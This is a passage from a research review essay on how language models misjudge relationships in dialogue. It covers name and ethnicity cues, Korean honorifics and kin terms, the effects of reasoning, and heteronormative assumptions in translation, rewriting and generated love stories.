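| Asian | 60.9% | 61.4% | 65.9% | 5.0 points |
| Black | 61.5% | 64.2% | 65.2% | 3.7 points |
| Hispanic | 62.9% | 65.1% | 70.0% | 7.1 points |
| White | 63.8% | 63.1% | 68.2% | 4.4 points |

If the model couldn't identify which Asian names were women's, the first and third columns should be about equal for them, but they differ by five points, slightly more than for White names. This test didn't use the same 80 names, though it included half of the Asian women's names that the probe examined. With about a dozen names on each side, a few unusual ones could have produced some of the difference. Even so, the difference is hard to explain if the model gets no gender information from Asian names.

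The table also suggests that the placeholders X and Y raise recall for some reason unrelated to gender, perhaps because a transcript containing them looks like an exercise. With both names hidden, recall in that experiment was 68.9%. Replacing just one placeholder with a gender-neutral name lowered recall by four to seven points, depending on the ethnic group. The three unexplained points for Asian names may therefore reflect only the difference between a name and a letter.

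The model's difficulty inferring gender from the Asian names may well explain part of the drop, but the evidence doesn't show that it explains all of it. A better experiment would state the speakers' genders, for instance in an opening line identifying Huong as a woman and Tuan as a man. It would also include White names that are equally rare and equally uninformative about gender. If gender is the whole explanation, both sets of names should have equally low recall without the added line and match the recall for Mary and James with it. If recall were still lower for the Asian names with genders stated, researchers would have to consider other explanations, including a stereotype about Asian people and romance.

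An easier check would use the data Sancheti and colleagues already have. In the 56 restored conversations, words such as "sir" reveal a speaker's gender whatever the name. If the drop for Asian names occurs because the model can't infer gender from them, it should be smaller in those conversations than in the other 271.

### What else a name carries

Nearly all of the 20 "Asian" names are Vietnamese, written without their accents, so two different names, Thu and Thư, look the same. There are no obviously Indian, Japanese or Filipino names. The list also leaves out the many Asian Americans called Jennifer or David, because most people with those names aren't Asian. The experiment therefore can't show how the models treat Asian couples in general. An American script with Vietnamese names also isn't a Vietnamese conversation, which might contain other clues to the relationship, as forms of address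 do in Korean.

Some names on the lists are also ordinary words, so a transcript line that begins with "Sang" or "Hang" could confuse a model for reasons unrelated to ethnicity. The Hispanic list includes Jesus, which is usually an exclamation in American film scripts.

Names also differ in how common they are. Mary and James appear often in English text, while Hieu is rare. Models split text into fragments called tokens, and a common name is usually a single token, while a rare one is often split into several. An and Rudinger found that White names and men's names were more likely to be single tokens in BERT. Ethnicity still affected BERT's mistakes when they held the number of tokens fixed, and the number of tokens still affected its mistakes when they held ethnicity and gender fixed. If a model treats Mary and Hieu differently, the cause could therefore be ethnicity, rarity or both.

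Abdullah X's study included a third set of surnames that were rare but not elite. All eight models associated elite surnames with high status more strongly than they did these rare surnames, so rarity couldn't explain the association. Sancheti and colleagues' ethnicity experiment had no comparable set of rare White names.

The age a name suggests could be especially misleading when a model infers relationships. Barbara suggests a woman born around the 1940s, and Jalen a man born since the 1990s. Both names are on the list, and a model that labels them parent and child may be responding to the apparent age gap rather than to the fact that one name is typically White and the other Black. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six models choose between pairs of first names to fill a blank in a sentence. Across 300,000 answers, the models chose older,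 more popular and White names more often, and a name's age affected their choices more than its ethnic association did.

Names also carry associations with class and religion. In Germany, for example, people associate Kevin with a lower social class. For *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini invent profiles of people. When only the names indicated that the people were White, the model made 80% of them Jewish, which differed significantly from its answers when the prompt said "White" outright. The names evidently suggested something more specific than the researchers intended.

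*Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) describes a name-replacement test on a search model. Names changed the search scores substantially, but numbers and made-up strings also raised the model's responses, so the test couldn't show that the model was responding to race or gender. In relationship inference, adding names that belong to no ethnic group would help separate a reaction to Vietnamese names from a reaction to anything unfamiliar.

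### When a name doesn't identify the person

In *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024) object more broadly to using names as stand-ins for identity. A name may reflect what parents chose, how strangers perceive someone or how that person identifies, and these can all differ. Andrea is usually a man in Italy and a woman in Germany. Some trans people choose a new name that expresses their gender, and others choose a neutral one. The only way to know how often inferences from a name are wrong is to ask the people who have it.

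Excluding ambiguous names creates another problem. A list of names whose bearers are at least 90% Asian and at least 90% female is easy to interpret, but it represents only people with such names. Sancheti and colleagues included gender-neutral names in their first experiment, but not in the one on ethnicity.

Writing a name in the Latin alphabet can remove information about gender. In Chinese, the meaning of a name's characters often indicates gender, but Pinyin, the standard Latin spelling, records only their sound, and many characters share each sound. *For the Misgendered Chinese in Gender Bias Research* (2024) reports that popular tools for guessing gender do poorly on names in Pinyin for this reason. *The Legibility Gap* (2026) reports that one widely used tool also returns "unknown" for most Thai, Korean and Indonesian names.

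Newer language models also have difficulty with such names, but they often don't guess. Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, gave models 10,000 Chinese given names in Pinyin, deliberately including many that both men and women use. Always choosing a name's majority gender would be right for only 80% of the people who have these names. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave no gender for 72% of the names, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave none for 92%. When they did give a gender, it matched the majority 88% and 85% of the time, respectively.

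For many of these names, "unknown" is the right answer. But each Vietnamese name in the relationship experiment belongs overwhelmingly to one gender in American records. A person familiar with Vietnamese names would know Huong's gender, so a model that can't identify it needs better information about names. For an ambiguous Pinyin name, the model needs to infer the relationship without the speakers' genders.

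Names are an unreliable guide to ethnicity too. Pipal and colleagues tested models and older tools against the self-reported race of 17,998 North Carolina voters. The best tool that labelled everyone was right 78.5% of the time. A tool that used only surnames labelled 82% of Black voters White. Claude Haiku was right for 89% of the voters it labelled, but it left half of all voters and three quarters of Black voters unlabelled.

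A model can decline to answer a question about a name and still have associations with it. In Abdullah X's study, GPT-5.4 Mini declined to infer status from any surname when it had the option, but still favoured elite surnames when it had to give numbers. A speaker's name could likewise influence a model's judgement of the relationship even if the model won't name the speaker's ethnicity.

### The case for using names

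Gautam and colleagues accept studies of what a model associates with names, and consider it marginally acceptable to draw wider conclusions about gender bias from invented people. They object to treating names as reliable evidence about real people. The relationship experiment uses film characters, and its central claim is about how a model's answers change, so the claim holds even if a particular Jack is a woman or a particular Huong isn't Vietnamese.

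Morla and colleagues offer a similar defence of their test, which asked four models to make hiring, lending and medical decisions and changed only the names. They acknowledge that the names they used suggest social class and familiarity as well as race, and claim to measure only the models' response to all three together. This is reasonable for relationship inference, because names in real transcripts carry all their associations too. If a model mistakes a Vietnamese American couple for colleagues, the couple has the same problem whether the model responded to their ethnicity or to the rarity of their names.

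Results might also depend on which names a test uses. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using three lists of names with little overlap and 14.8 million requests for medical, legal and salary advice. For each racial group, the lists changed the models' answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. But the correlation between the effects of Black and White names was also about 0.99. The lists may agree mostly because adding any name changes the answers in much the same way, so their agreement is weak evidence that they measure a response to race.

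The same study found that models often don't connect a name with the group it is meant to suggest. When asked about the race of users with typically Black names, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" between 9% and 36% of the time, depending on the list of names, and Llama 3.1 8B between 5% and 11%. Across all the cues, including dialect and direct statements of race, the models' advice usually depended more on the race they inferred than on the race the researchers meant to convey. A test that finds no difference between Black and White names may therefore miss a bias that appears when the speakers' race is clearer. The finding that mixed couples faced no clear penalty has the same limitation.

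Stating ethnicity directly would make the signal clearer, but people rarely do so in conversation, and models may react differently to a label than to a name. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several kinds of cue and reporting the result for each. They found that relying on one kind would get the direction of a racial difference wrong in about a third of cases, though names rarely disagreed with the majority of the other cues. Following this advice for relationship inference would mean repeating the experiment with stated ethnicities and a wider range of Asian names, after checking what each model infers from them.

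## Expectations about how parents, spouses and colleagues talk

A model can make a stereotyped assumption even when a transcript has no names. Suppose a woman who runs a restaurant tells the cook, "Table six, now, and fix that apron." The cook may be her husband, but a reader who expects spouses to speak as equals will probably label them a boss and an employee. A role expectation is a belief about how people in a given relationship talk. These expectations are often useful, since parents tend to give more orders than siblings. They cause errors when a model gives them more weight than better evidence in the conversation.

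Most of the evidence about role expectations comes from SCRIPTS, a collection of English and Korean film dialogue that Kim and colleagues created for *Are they lovers or friends?*. They replaced the characters' names with placeholders such as A and B, partly to keep models from guessing anyone's gender, so first names can't explain the mistakes models make in this section.

### The dialogues and their labels

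SCRIPTS has 580 English dialogues from 28 American films and 567 Korean dialogues from 32 Korean films, all from 2000 or later. The dialogues average about ten turns, and 42% include a third speaker. Three annotators, who were native speakers or had lived in the country for at least ten years, read each dialogue.

DDRel gives each pair of characters one label for a whole film. In SCRIPTS, every relationship gets one of three labels for the particular scene:

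- Unlikely: at least two of the three annotators thought the dialogue clearly contradicted it. They chose from a list of 27 relationships.
- Highly Likely: at least one annotator wrote it down as a relationship the dialogue strongly supports. Each could write up to five, in their own words.
- Less Likely: everything else on the list.

In Kim and colleagues' dataset, an average English dialogue has 3.6 relationships labeled Highly Likely and 18.5 labeled Unlikely. In one scene, for example, a model can answer either "police and victim" or "police officer and civilian".

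The annotators agreed much more about which relationships between two speakers were unlikely than about which were highly likely. Kim and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the number of labels two annotators shared by the number that either of them used. The average was 0.84 in English and 0.69 in Korean for Unlikely labels, but 0.27 and 0.34 for Highly Likely ones. These averages exclude the 13% of dialogues on which the three annotators' Highly Likely labels had nothing in common, which would have lowered agreement further.

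Annotators also rated how intimate, formal and hierarchical each conversation was. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was between 0.31 and 0.41 in English and between 0.38 and 0.47 in Korean. People often disagree about whether one speaker is in charge, so it is not always clear whether a model has judged hierarchy wrongly.

When Kim and colleagues compared their scene annotations with labels for the whole film, 19% of the film labels didn't fit the scene. For example, a husband and wife who are both lawyers may talk only as colleagues throughout a scene. People also conduct the same kind of relationship in very different ways. Friends are typically intimate, informal and equal, but more than 40% of the friendships in SCRIPTS depart from that pattern in some way.

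### Results in English and Korean

Models received the list of relationships as examples but could answer in their own words. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer, including its own, matched a Highly Likely or an Unlikely label. Two of the researchers checked 100 sampled answers in each language and found that GPT-4o had judged 98% of the English answers and 86% of the Korean ones correctly.

| Model | English: Highly Likely | English: Unlikely | Korean: Highly Likely | Korean: Unlikely |
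|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 10.9% | 69.3% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5 | 79.4% | 7.6% | 79.0% | 24.3% |
| o3 (one run) | 80.7% | 8.6% | 74.2% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.8% | 15.5% | 58.9% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.3% | 30.7% | 32.1% | 52.2% |

Every model except o3 answered five times per dialogue, and the Highly Likely rate uses its most common answer. With 580 dialogues, a rate near 79% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so GPT-4o, GPT-5 and o3 are effectively tied in English.

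The 58–69% that Kim and colleagues report in their abstract for current models in Korean applies to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. GPT-5 did as well in Korean as in English by this measure, but its Unlikely rate was three times as high in Korean.

Some of that difference comes from the labels. Annotators marked an average of 23.1 of the 27 relationships as Unlikely for each Korean dialogue, compared with 18.5 for each English one. Picking a relationship at random would therefore give an Unlikely answer 86% of the time in Korean and 69% in English. The films also differ, and GPT-4o is a less accurate judge in Korean. The models probably understand Korean dialogue less well, but these rates don't show by how much.

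GPT-5's two Korean rates add up to 103%, because a dialogue can count towards both. In the caption to their main results, Kim and colleagues explain that the Unlikely rate counts dialogues where an unlikely relationship appears anywhere in the model's responses. If a model answers "friends" four times and "siblings" once, and "siblings" is Unlikely, the dialogue counts as both a success and an error. (Elsewhere they define both rates by the most common answer. Even then, an answer that names two relationships could count twice, since GPT-4o judges each relationship separately.)

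### A father who sounds like a brother

In one English scene, a child asks whether B is "seeing Mom tomorrow" at "my parent-teacher thing", and says it will be the first time in a while. B notices the child moping. The child admits to being madly in love with a girl who wants someone else, and B asks about her. All the annotators labelled the two a parent and child, but GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama labelled them siblings.

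"Mom" fits both answers, because siblings use the word for their mother when they talk to each other, and a father uses it when he talks to his child about her. The parent-teacher meeting is much better evidence. B is going and will see the mother there, which suggests that the child's parents live apart and B is the father. An older brother could go in a parent's place, but nothing in the scene suggests that.

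The models' written reasoning focused on tone. GPT-4o's response described the conversation as "more peer-like rather than hierarchical or guiding". Llama's called it unlikely that a parent would discuss the girl "in such a casual way", and Qwen's included a similar point. These responses relied on an expectation about how parents talk, with more confidence than the evidence justified. That expectation also implies that a father who listens to his child's troubles without giving advice is not behaving like a father.

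The expectation has some basis. In the PRIDE example where A reminds B about homework, A's gently commanding tone was good evidence that A was B's parent. But the absence of such a tone is weaker evidence that a speaker isn't a parent, since few parents give orders in every conversation. The models gave this absence more weight than a school meeting that parents attend.

Gemini's output gave a different reason, that B was a bachelor and the child's parents were dead, but neither detail is in the scene. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a stereotyped idea of family roles, but making up facts is a separate fault that can occur without any stereotype about families.

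One scene can't show how often role expectations cause errors, but Kim and colleagues also sorted 30 of GPT-4o's failures in each language by cause. In English, the most common cause was failure to combine several cues, which accounted for 11 of the 30. Failure to recognise atypical relationships, the group that includes the father and son, accounted for at most 11.

Some errors that seem to come from expectations about families have a simpler cause. In another scene, a police officer asks a householder about an elderly man who has gone missing from a nursing home. The householder points out an old man in the house and says, "that's my Dad". GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama all labelled the officer and the householder as parent and child. They applied the word "Dad" to one of the speakers instead of the old man, even though the householder had greeted the other speaker as "Officer".

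### Two detectives without honorifics

In a Korean scene, two detectives look at a dead body. They talk casually and swear a little, and one tells the other to go and take a closer look. The annotators labelled them friends or coworkers, but GPT-4o, Gemini and Qwen labelled them a supervisor and a subordinate.

In English this would be a fair guess, because many people swear in front of their boss. It is much less likely to be right in Korean, where verb endings indicate how the speaker is addressing the listener. "Have you eaten?" is *bap meogeosseoyo?* in a polite style and *bap meogeosseo?* in an intimate one. The difference is one syllable, but using the intimate form with a new boss would be startling.

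*Exploring Korean Politeness Across Online and Offline Interactions* (edited by Mary Shin Kim, 2024) describes six such speech levels, two of them honorific. People generally use the honorific levels with someone of higher standing or in formal settings, and the others with equals or people of lower standing, or in informal settings. So if A were B's supervisor, A could speak this way, but B would normally reply with honorific endings. Neither detective uses them, so the two are probably equals.

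GPT-4o listed the missing honorifics in its written reasoning, along with the topic of work and B's willingness to follow an instruction. It gave most weight to the instruction and too little to the missing honorifics. The expectation that one colleague doesn't tell another what to do may also have contributed to the error.

Kim and colleagues reject the models' answer because they expect Korean subordinates to use honorifics, which is itself an expectation about roles. It is well founded, but it has exceptions in both directions. In Mary Shin Kim's collection, Hanwool Choe analyses text messages in which a husband and wife of the same age use honorific endings with each other to express equality. Other researchers in the collection found that adults use them with small children when giving praise, thanks or instructions. A model that treats honorifics as a sign of rank could mistake the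 couple for colleagues and the child for someone of high rank.

*Fluttering Semi-honorifics* (2026) describes a style of flirting in which young Koreans switch between polite and intimate endings, often when a younger man talks to an older woman. The mixture suits people who are close but not yet a couple. A model might label the speakers junior and senior colleagues if it relied only on the polite endings, or friends if it relied only on the intimate ones.

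### "Mother" and "brother" for people who aren't related

Korean speakers also use family words for people outside the family. *Eomeoni* means "mother", but someone might also use it to address a friend's mother or an older woman. According to Kim and colleagues, when the word appeared, GPT-4o and the other models often predicted that the speakers were parent and child.

The practice comes partly from a reluctance to use first names. Language on the Move's *More than meets the eye* explains that Koreans consider it rude to call an older or more senior person by their first name, so they use titles or family words instead, such as *sajangnim*, "company president", or *unni*, a woman's word for her older sister. Indiana University's *Extended use of Kin terms* lists similar uses of "uncle" for a middle-aged man and "grandma" for an old woman.

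People who have just met may have to settle which words to use with each other. Mee-Jeong Park, also writing in Mary Shin Kim's collection, examined Korean talk and reality shows in which new acquaintances compared ages. Two people of the same age could become "friends", while others became older and younger "siblings". When one man calls another *hyung*, "older brother", it is therefore evidence that the speaker is younger and the two are fairly close, but weak evidence that they are brothers.

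Family words are stronger evidence of kinship in some languages than in others. In *Relationality and the fictive use of kinship terms*, a 2025 survey of native speakers, Chinese respondents reported using family words for non-relatives most often and Japanese respondents hardly at all. A model that learned to discount "older brother" as evidence of kinship in Korean should discount it less in Japanese.

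Korean speakers also use words such as "teacher" for themselves. A teacher may tell a pupil, "Teacher told you to do this", and a model may interpret "teacher" as a third person. Parents are often called by their child's name, as in "Minsu's dad", so a speaker who says this may be talking to Minsu's father rather than about him.

This helps explain why Kim and colleagues attributed 46% of the Korean failures they examined to features of Korean language or culture. Endings and forms of address indicate the relationship throughout a Korean conversation, so a model that misreads them replaces some of the best available evidence with misleading evidence. The figure is imprecise because it represents about 14 of 30 failures by a single model, which is compatible with anything from 30% to 64%. The categories of failure also overlap. Kim and colleagues use the detectives to illustrate failure to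 combine cues, but the mistake depends on Korean honorifics, and counting such cases differently would change the percentage.

### Stereotype or ignorance?

A model may make more mistakes with Korean families than with American ones because its Korean is too weak, not because it stereotypes Koreans. Kim and colleagues found that Qwen got Korean vocabulary wrong, reading *hyungsoo*, an older brother's wife, as "older brother", and *hyungnim*, a respectful form of "older brother", as "father".

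Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Recognized but Not Produced*, tested such vocabulary more directly. They had five open models write birthday greetings and wedding invitations in Hindi, Tamil and Korean to a stated relative, such as a father's elder brother. Even though the prompt stated the relationship, the best model, GLM-5.1, used an accepted word only 72% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B managed 24%. Llama didn't write a single Korean letter in its 162 Korean messages. When it could choose from four Korean words, though, it picked the right one in all 27 cases. (The wrong options were not especially close in meaning, so this was a fairly easy test.)

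If the models treated the father's side of the family as the normal one, they should have done better with words for paternal relatives. In Hindi they did, by an average of 43 percentage points, although the gap was 90 points for GPT-OSS-120B and only three for GLM-5.1. The Korean gap of four points is probably noise, since the Tamil gap was nine points even though four of the five pairs of relatives share a word in Tamil. The Korean errors therefore look more like difficulty with the words than a bias toward the father's side. Even the Hindi gap may only reflect how often each word appears in the training data.

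A word's dictionary meaning isn't enough to infer a relationship, and can even be misleading. Koreans call other women *eomeoni* besides their own mothers, but a model that has learned only that the word means "mother" will label every woman addressed that way as the speaker's mother. This gap in knowledge is easy to mistake for a stereotype because the errors all lean towards family.

A researcher could start by asking the model what the word means and whom people call by it. If the answers are wrong, the likely cause is a lack of information about the word. If they are right and the model still labels a customer and a shop assistant as mother and child, it is giving the word too much weight. The error about the father and son is a clearer case of a role expectation, because their scene is in English and every model that misread it can explain what a parent-teacher meeting is.

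The cause of a misjudged relationship matters less to the people in the conversation. Kim and colleagues describe a Korean scene in which Gemini 2.5 Flash mistook a shop assistant and a customer for a mother and child. When they asked whether one should give the other their home address on request, Gemini raised no objection. Teaching the model more Korean might prevent that mistake, but it wouldn't help with the father and son.

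### Giving the model the speakers' age, gender and rank

Kim and colleagues tried adding information to the prompt. In one version they stated the speakers' ages and genders, as the annotators had judged them. In another they stated how intimate, formal and hierarchical the conversation was. The table shows how many percentage points the Highly Likely rate rose or fell with each addition.

| Model | English: age and gender | English: intimacy, formality, hierarchy | Korean: age and gender | Korean: intimacy, formality, hierarchy |
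|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −4.1 | −9.8 | −1.2 | +3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −4.1 | −15.6 | +1.2 | +8.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | +1.3 | −15.8 | −10.2 | −7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.1 | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.7 |

In English, the information often made the models' answers worse, although it was meant to help. It still reduced Unlikely answers for every model except Qwen. Stating age and gender lowered GPT-4o's English Unlikely rate by 4.8 points, while stating the other three qualities lowered it by only half a point. Adding those three also lowered GPT-4o's rate of Highly Likely answers by nearly ten points, and most of those were replaced by answers that were possible but not well supported.

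Role expectations may explain some of this. When the prompt stated that there was no hierarchy, the most common correction was from parent and child to friends. This reflects the expectation that parents outrank their children, which made the answer more plausible in those cases. The same kind of expectation made an answer worse in another scene, where a supervisor and a subordinate were close. When told that the conversation was intimate, GPT-4o misjudged their relationship despite clear forms of address.

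There are other possible explanations. Annotators often disagreed about these qualities, so some of the information was doubtful. The English prompt also called formality the "Pleasure level", while the Korean prompt used the ordinary word for it. This may be one reason the information helped GPT-4o and Gemini in Korean but not in English.

Age and gender always appeared together, and Kim and colleagues don't report results for different combinations of gender. The experiment therefore can't show whether telling a model that the speakers were a man and a woman made it more likely to call them a couple.

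Having a model predict the information first worked even worse. GPT-4o correctly predicted the speakers' ages 49% of the time, their genders 58% and the hierarchy 72%. Its Highly Likely rate in English fell by 15.1 points when it used its own predictions of age and gender, and by 4.1 points when it used the annotators' judgements.

### Does reasoning make stereotypes worse?

Kim and colleagues say in their abstract that reasoning step by step gives "minimal benefits" and can "occasionally amplify social biases". They tested this in two ways. The first was to add "Think step by step" to the prompt (chain-of-thought prompting). The table gives the rates without and with that instruction for five of the seven models. The changes discussed below are calculated from these rates, because some of the differences that Kim and colleagues print beside the rates don't match them.

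| Model | English: Highly Likely | English: Unlikely | Korean: Highly Likely | Korean: Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.1% → 80.2% | 10.9% → 9.7% | 69.3% → 69.5% | 21.9% → 20.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.8% → 74.1% | 15.5% → 12.7% | 58.9% → 60.3% | 32.0% → 20.1% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 56.5% → 68.8% | 23.6% → 15.1% | 42.3% → 49.7% | 33.5% → 36.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.3% → 54.1% | 30.7% → 26.7% | 32.1% → 30.0% | 52.2% → 57.7% |
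| Qwen 3 32B | 56.2% → 69.4% | 22.8% → 17.4% | 55.2% → 62.6% | 37.2% → 65.8% |

"Minimal benefits" is accurate for GPT-4o, but the three smaller models each gained 12 or 13 points in English, far more than chance would produce with 580 dialogues. In each language, the Highly Likely rate rose for six of the seven models.

Qwen 3 32B had an odd result in Korean, where Highly Likely and Unlikely answers both became more common and together reached 128%. Two other models showed the same pattern. The models may have made many more bad guesses, but a model that reasons at length also mentions more relationships, including some it rejects. If GPT-4o judged every relationship mentioned, the Unlikely rate would rise even when the final answer was good.

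In the second test, Kim and colleagues compared models with and without a built-in thinking mode, which produces a long chain of reasoning before the answer. Each model answered once. In English, thinking raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's Highly Likely rate from 75.9% to 77.6% and Qwen 3 14B's from 62.3% to 67.3%. In Korean, Gemini's Highly Likely rate fell from 58.2% to 53.8%, but its Unlikely rate also fell, from 31.8% to 23.9%. Thinking can't be turned off in OpenAI's o3, so they compared it with GPT-4o, a different model and therefore a poor control.

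They report that none of the differences was statistically significant, which is surprising for the largest ones. Gemini's eight-point drop in Unlikely answers, for instance, would be significant in a simple test that treats the 567 dialogues as independent. But the drop was an improvement, so it doesn't support the claim about social biases either.

Neither test measured social bias. The rates show how often a model's answers were plausible, but not whether its errors followed a stereotype. The evidence for stereotyping comes from the models' written reasoning, in which they assumed that parents outrank children and that spouses are equals. Kim and colleagues don't report how often they made these assumptions, or whether the same models made the same mistakes without reasoning, so the models may have labelled the father and son as siblings either way.

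A model's written reasoning also may not reflect what caused its answer. Kim and colleagues note in an earlier version of the paper that such explanations are often unfaithful in this way. GPT-4o may have chosen "siblings" because of the word "Mom" and then mentioned the casual tone because it sounded like a good reason.

The data for a proper test already exist, since the annotators rated the hierarchy in every scene. A researcher could compare parent-and-child scenes where the two talk as equals with those where the parent is in charge. If reasoning amplifies the stereotype, it should widen the accuracy gap between the two groups.

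Research on other tasks suggests that the effect of reasoning on social bias depends on the model. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) had models match words to social groups, for example by pairing "Ben" or "Julia" with words about careers and families. They tested 15 stereotypes and scored bias from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Turning on reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.1's average from 0.59 to 0.18, and o3 scored 0.13 compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason by default. The scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed.

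Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, tested models on questions about gender that the text didn't give enough information to answer. On one set, step-by-step prompting raised the share of questions that Llama 3 8B correctly called unanswerable from 43% to 76%. On another, it lowered the share for QwQ, a model trained to reason, from 85% to 68%. Some of the models' reasoning was logically sound but still ended in a biased answer. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) gives an example of a model repeating a stereotype over several sentences before answering wrongly, but also reports that turning reasoning off altogether made performance worse.

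## The same presumptions in translation, summaries and stories

A model that labels relationships can mistake two women who are married to each other for friends. That mistake is harder to make when translating or rewriting a sentence about somebody's wife, because the sentence states the relationship. In those tasks, models typically keep the couple but change one partner's gender.

### Translating "her wife"

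In the Spanish sentence *La abogada besó a su esposa*, the nouns show that the lawyer and her spouse are both women, but *su* can mean either "his" or "her". In English, "lawyer" has no gender, so only the pronoun can show that the lawyer is a woman. Translating the sentence as "The lawyer kissed his wife" instead of "The lawyer kissed her wife" turns the lawyer into a man.

In *Whose wife is it anyway?*, Stewart and Mihalcea (2024) used this difference to test the translation services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft in 2023. They combined 100 occupation words, in male and female forms, with six partner words and five sentence patterns, such as "X met Y on a date", to make up to 3,000 sentences each in Spanish, French and Italian. They counted a translation as correct if the English pronoun matched the gender of the occupation word.

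Of the three services, Amazon's did best on same-gender couples, but it got only 51% of the pronouns right, compared with 100% for different-gender couples. Across all three, accuracy for same-gender couples ranged from 15% when the subject was a judge to 66% when the subject was an athlete.

A program could score 100% on the different-gender sentences without using the occupation word, by always choosing the pronoun opposite to the partner's gender. It would then get every same-gender sentence wrong. If Amazon's service followed that rule whenever it ignored the occupation word, it was using the word only about half the time.

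Translation systems also tend to use masculine words by default. This could explain "his wife", but not why a male lawyer's husband becomes "her husband". A preference for "his" would make sentences about two men easier to translate than sentences about two women, but Stewart and Mihalcea found the sentences about men slightly harder. It would also cause errors in sentences about a woman and her husband, which Amazon's service translated correctly.

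Stewart and Mihalcea then looked for what made errors on same-gender couples more likely. They emphasise that accuracy was lower for better-paid jobs and for jobs with older workers, and suggest that the systems had learned conservative norms about such people. But the word for the partner mattered far more. With everything else equal, the odds of a correct pronoun were about 20 times lower for "husband" or "wife" than for "fiancé" or "fiancée" (coefficient −2.98; e^−2.98 ≈ 0.05). A one-standard-deviation rise in income lowered the odds by only about 17%.

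A likely reason is that "his wife" and "her husband" are extremely common phrases in English, and a system trained to produce fluent text tends to produce them. The translation is still wrong, but this suggests the systems had learned which words go together more than any assumption about judges.

A 2025 review, *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, includes a small retest in the other direction. "The boy met with his partner" doesn't give the partner's gender, but an Italian translation usually has to. Google Translate made the boy's partner female (*compagna*) and, in a matching sentence, the girl's partner male (*compagno*). DeepL made both partners male in Italian, German and French. The review cites these sentences as evidence that heteronormative bias persists. Google's Italian fits that explanation, but DeepL's output looks more like a default to masculine words. A few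 example sentences can't show how often either happens, and nobody appears to have repeated the full 2023 test on newer systems.

### Rewriting a message

People also ask chatbots to summarise messages or change their style. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) collected 640 short English texts by 100 native speakers from Ireland, India and the United States. Most read like messages, emails or notes, and the average length was 66 words. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash each rewrote every text twice, once as journalism and once to make it funnier, producing 2,560 rewrites. A rewrite failed if it gave people a gender that the original didn't indicate, or changed one that it did. Gender-neutral wording was always acceptable.

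One text began, "Eli Thompson finished cooking dinner for the husband". In GPT-4o's version, Eli was waiting for "her husband". Eli is usually a man's name, so the model apparently treated a woman called Eli as more likely than a man with a husband. In another text, someone told a friend that Emma had just broken up with them, and Gemini's news report referred to "his partner, Emma". In a third, the writer was looking forward to calling Kelsey "my wife", and in Gemini's funny version Kelsey agreed to "make an honest man out of me".

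The same models sometimes avoided the presumption. When another writer announced a wedding and looked forward to calling Joselyn "my wife", GPT-4o wrote "their engagement". Gemini wrote "their husband" for a customer buying a present for "my husband".

The instructions may have encouraged some of the errors. Turning "Emma broke up with me" into a news story means replacing "me" with a third-person pronoun or noun. "Make an honest man out of me" is a stock joke about marriage, so a request for humour makes it more likely. But neither instruction required the model to choose a gender, since "their partner, Emma" would have worked just as well.

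These errors were rare, and belong to a wider class of side findings that made up 2.2% of the data, or about 56 rewrites if the percentage refers to all 2,560. In other cases from that class, GPT-4o assumed a hunter was a man, and Gemini turned a journalist called "they" into several journalists. At least one case is hardly an error, because Gemini changed "Regina's spouse" to "Regina's husband" where the original had already called the spouse "him".

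Kotek and colleagues don't report errors about couples separately, but such errors must occur in fewer than 2.2% of all rewrites. The rate could be much higher among texts that mention a partner, because only 130 of the 640 texts centre on a family word, and some of those words, such as "mom", don't refer to a partner.

When the original used "he" or "she" for its main character, the models changed that person's gender less than 5% of the time. Kotek and colleagues attribute these few changes to heteronormative assumptions. The models were much more likely to assign a gender when the original used "they" or no pronoun. The presumption therefore seems to have the most influence where the writer left something out.

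In the Emma and Kelsey examples, Gemini guessed the writer's gender from the partner's. In everyday use, models may more often guess the partner's gender from the writer's. For example, a man might ask for anniversary present ideas for "my partner" and get a list of necklaces. No published experiment from 2026 appears to measure how often models guess the gender of a user's partner.

### Inventing a couple

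Unlike a translation, a story may have no original couple for the model to misrepresent. If someone asks for a love story without describing the lovers, one story about a man and a woman is no evidence of bias, so researchers have to collect many stories and see which couples the model invents.

In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) asked five models from 2023, including ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, to write stories about couples without specifying the partners' genders. One prompt asked for a story of 100 words or less about "two American romantic partners who go on a date together". Others had the partners shopping, doing chores or moving to a new city. Each model wrote 8,000 stories, 1,000 for each of eight situations. The researchers inferred the partners' genders from pronouns, titles and words such as "boyfriend".

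More than 97% of the stories were about a man and a woman. Less common couples were rarer in the stories than they are in the US population. Taking the median of the five models, couples of two women appeared at 0.28 times their share of the population, and couples of two non-binary people at 0.04 times theirs.

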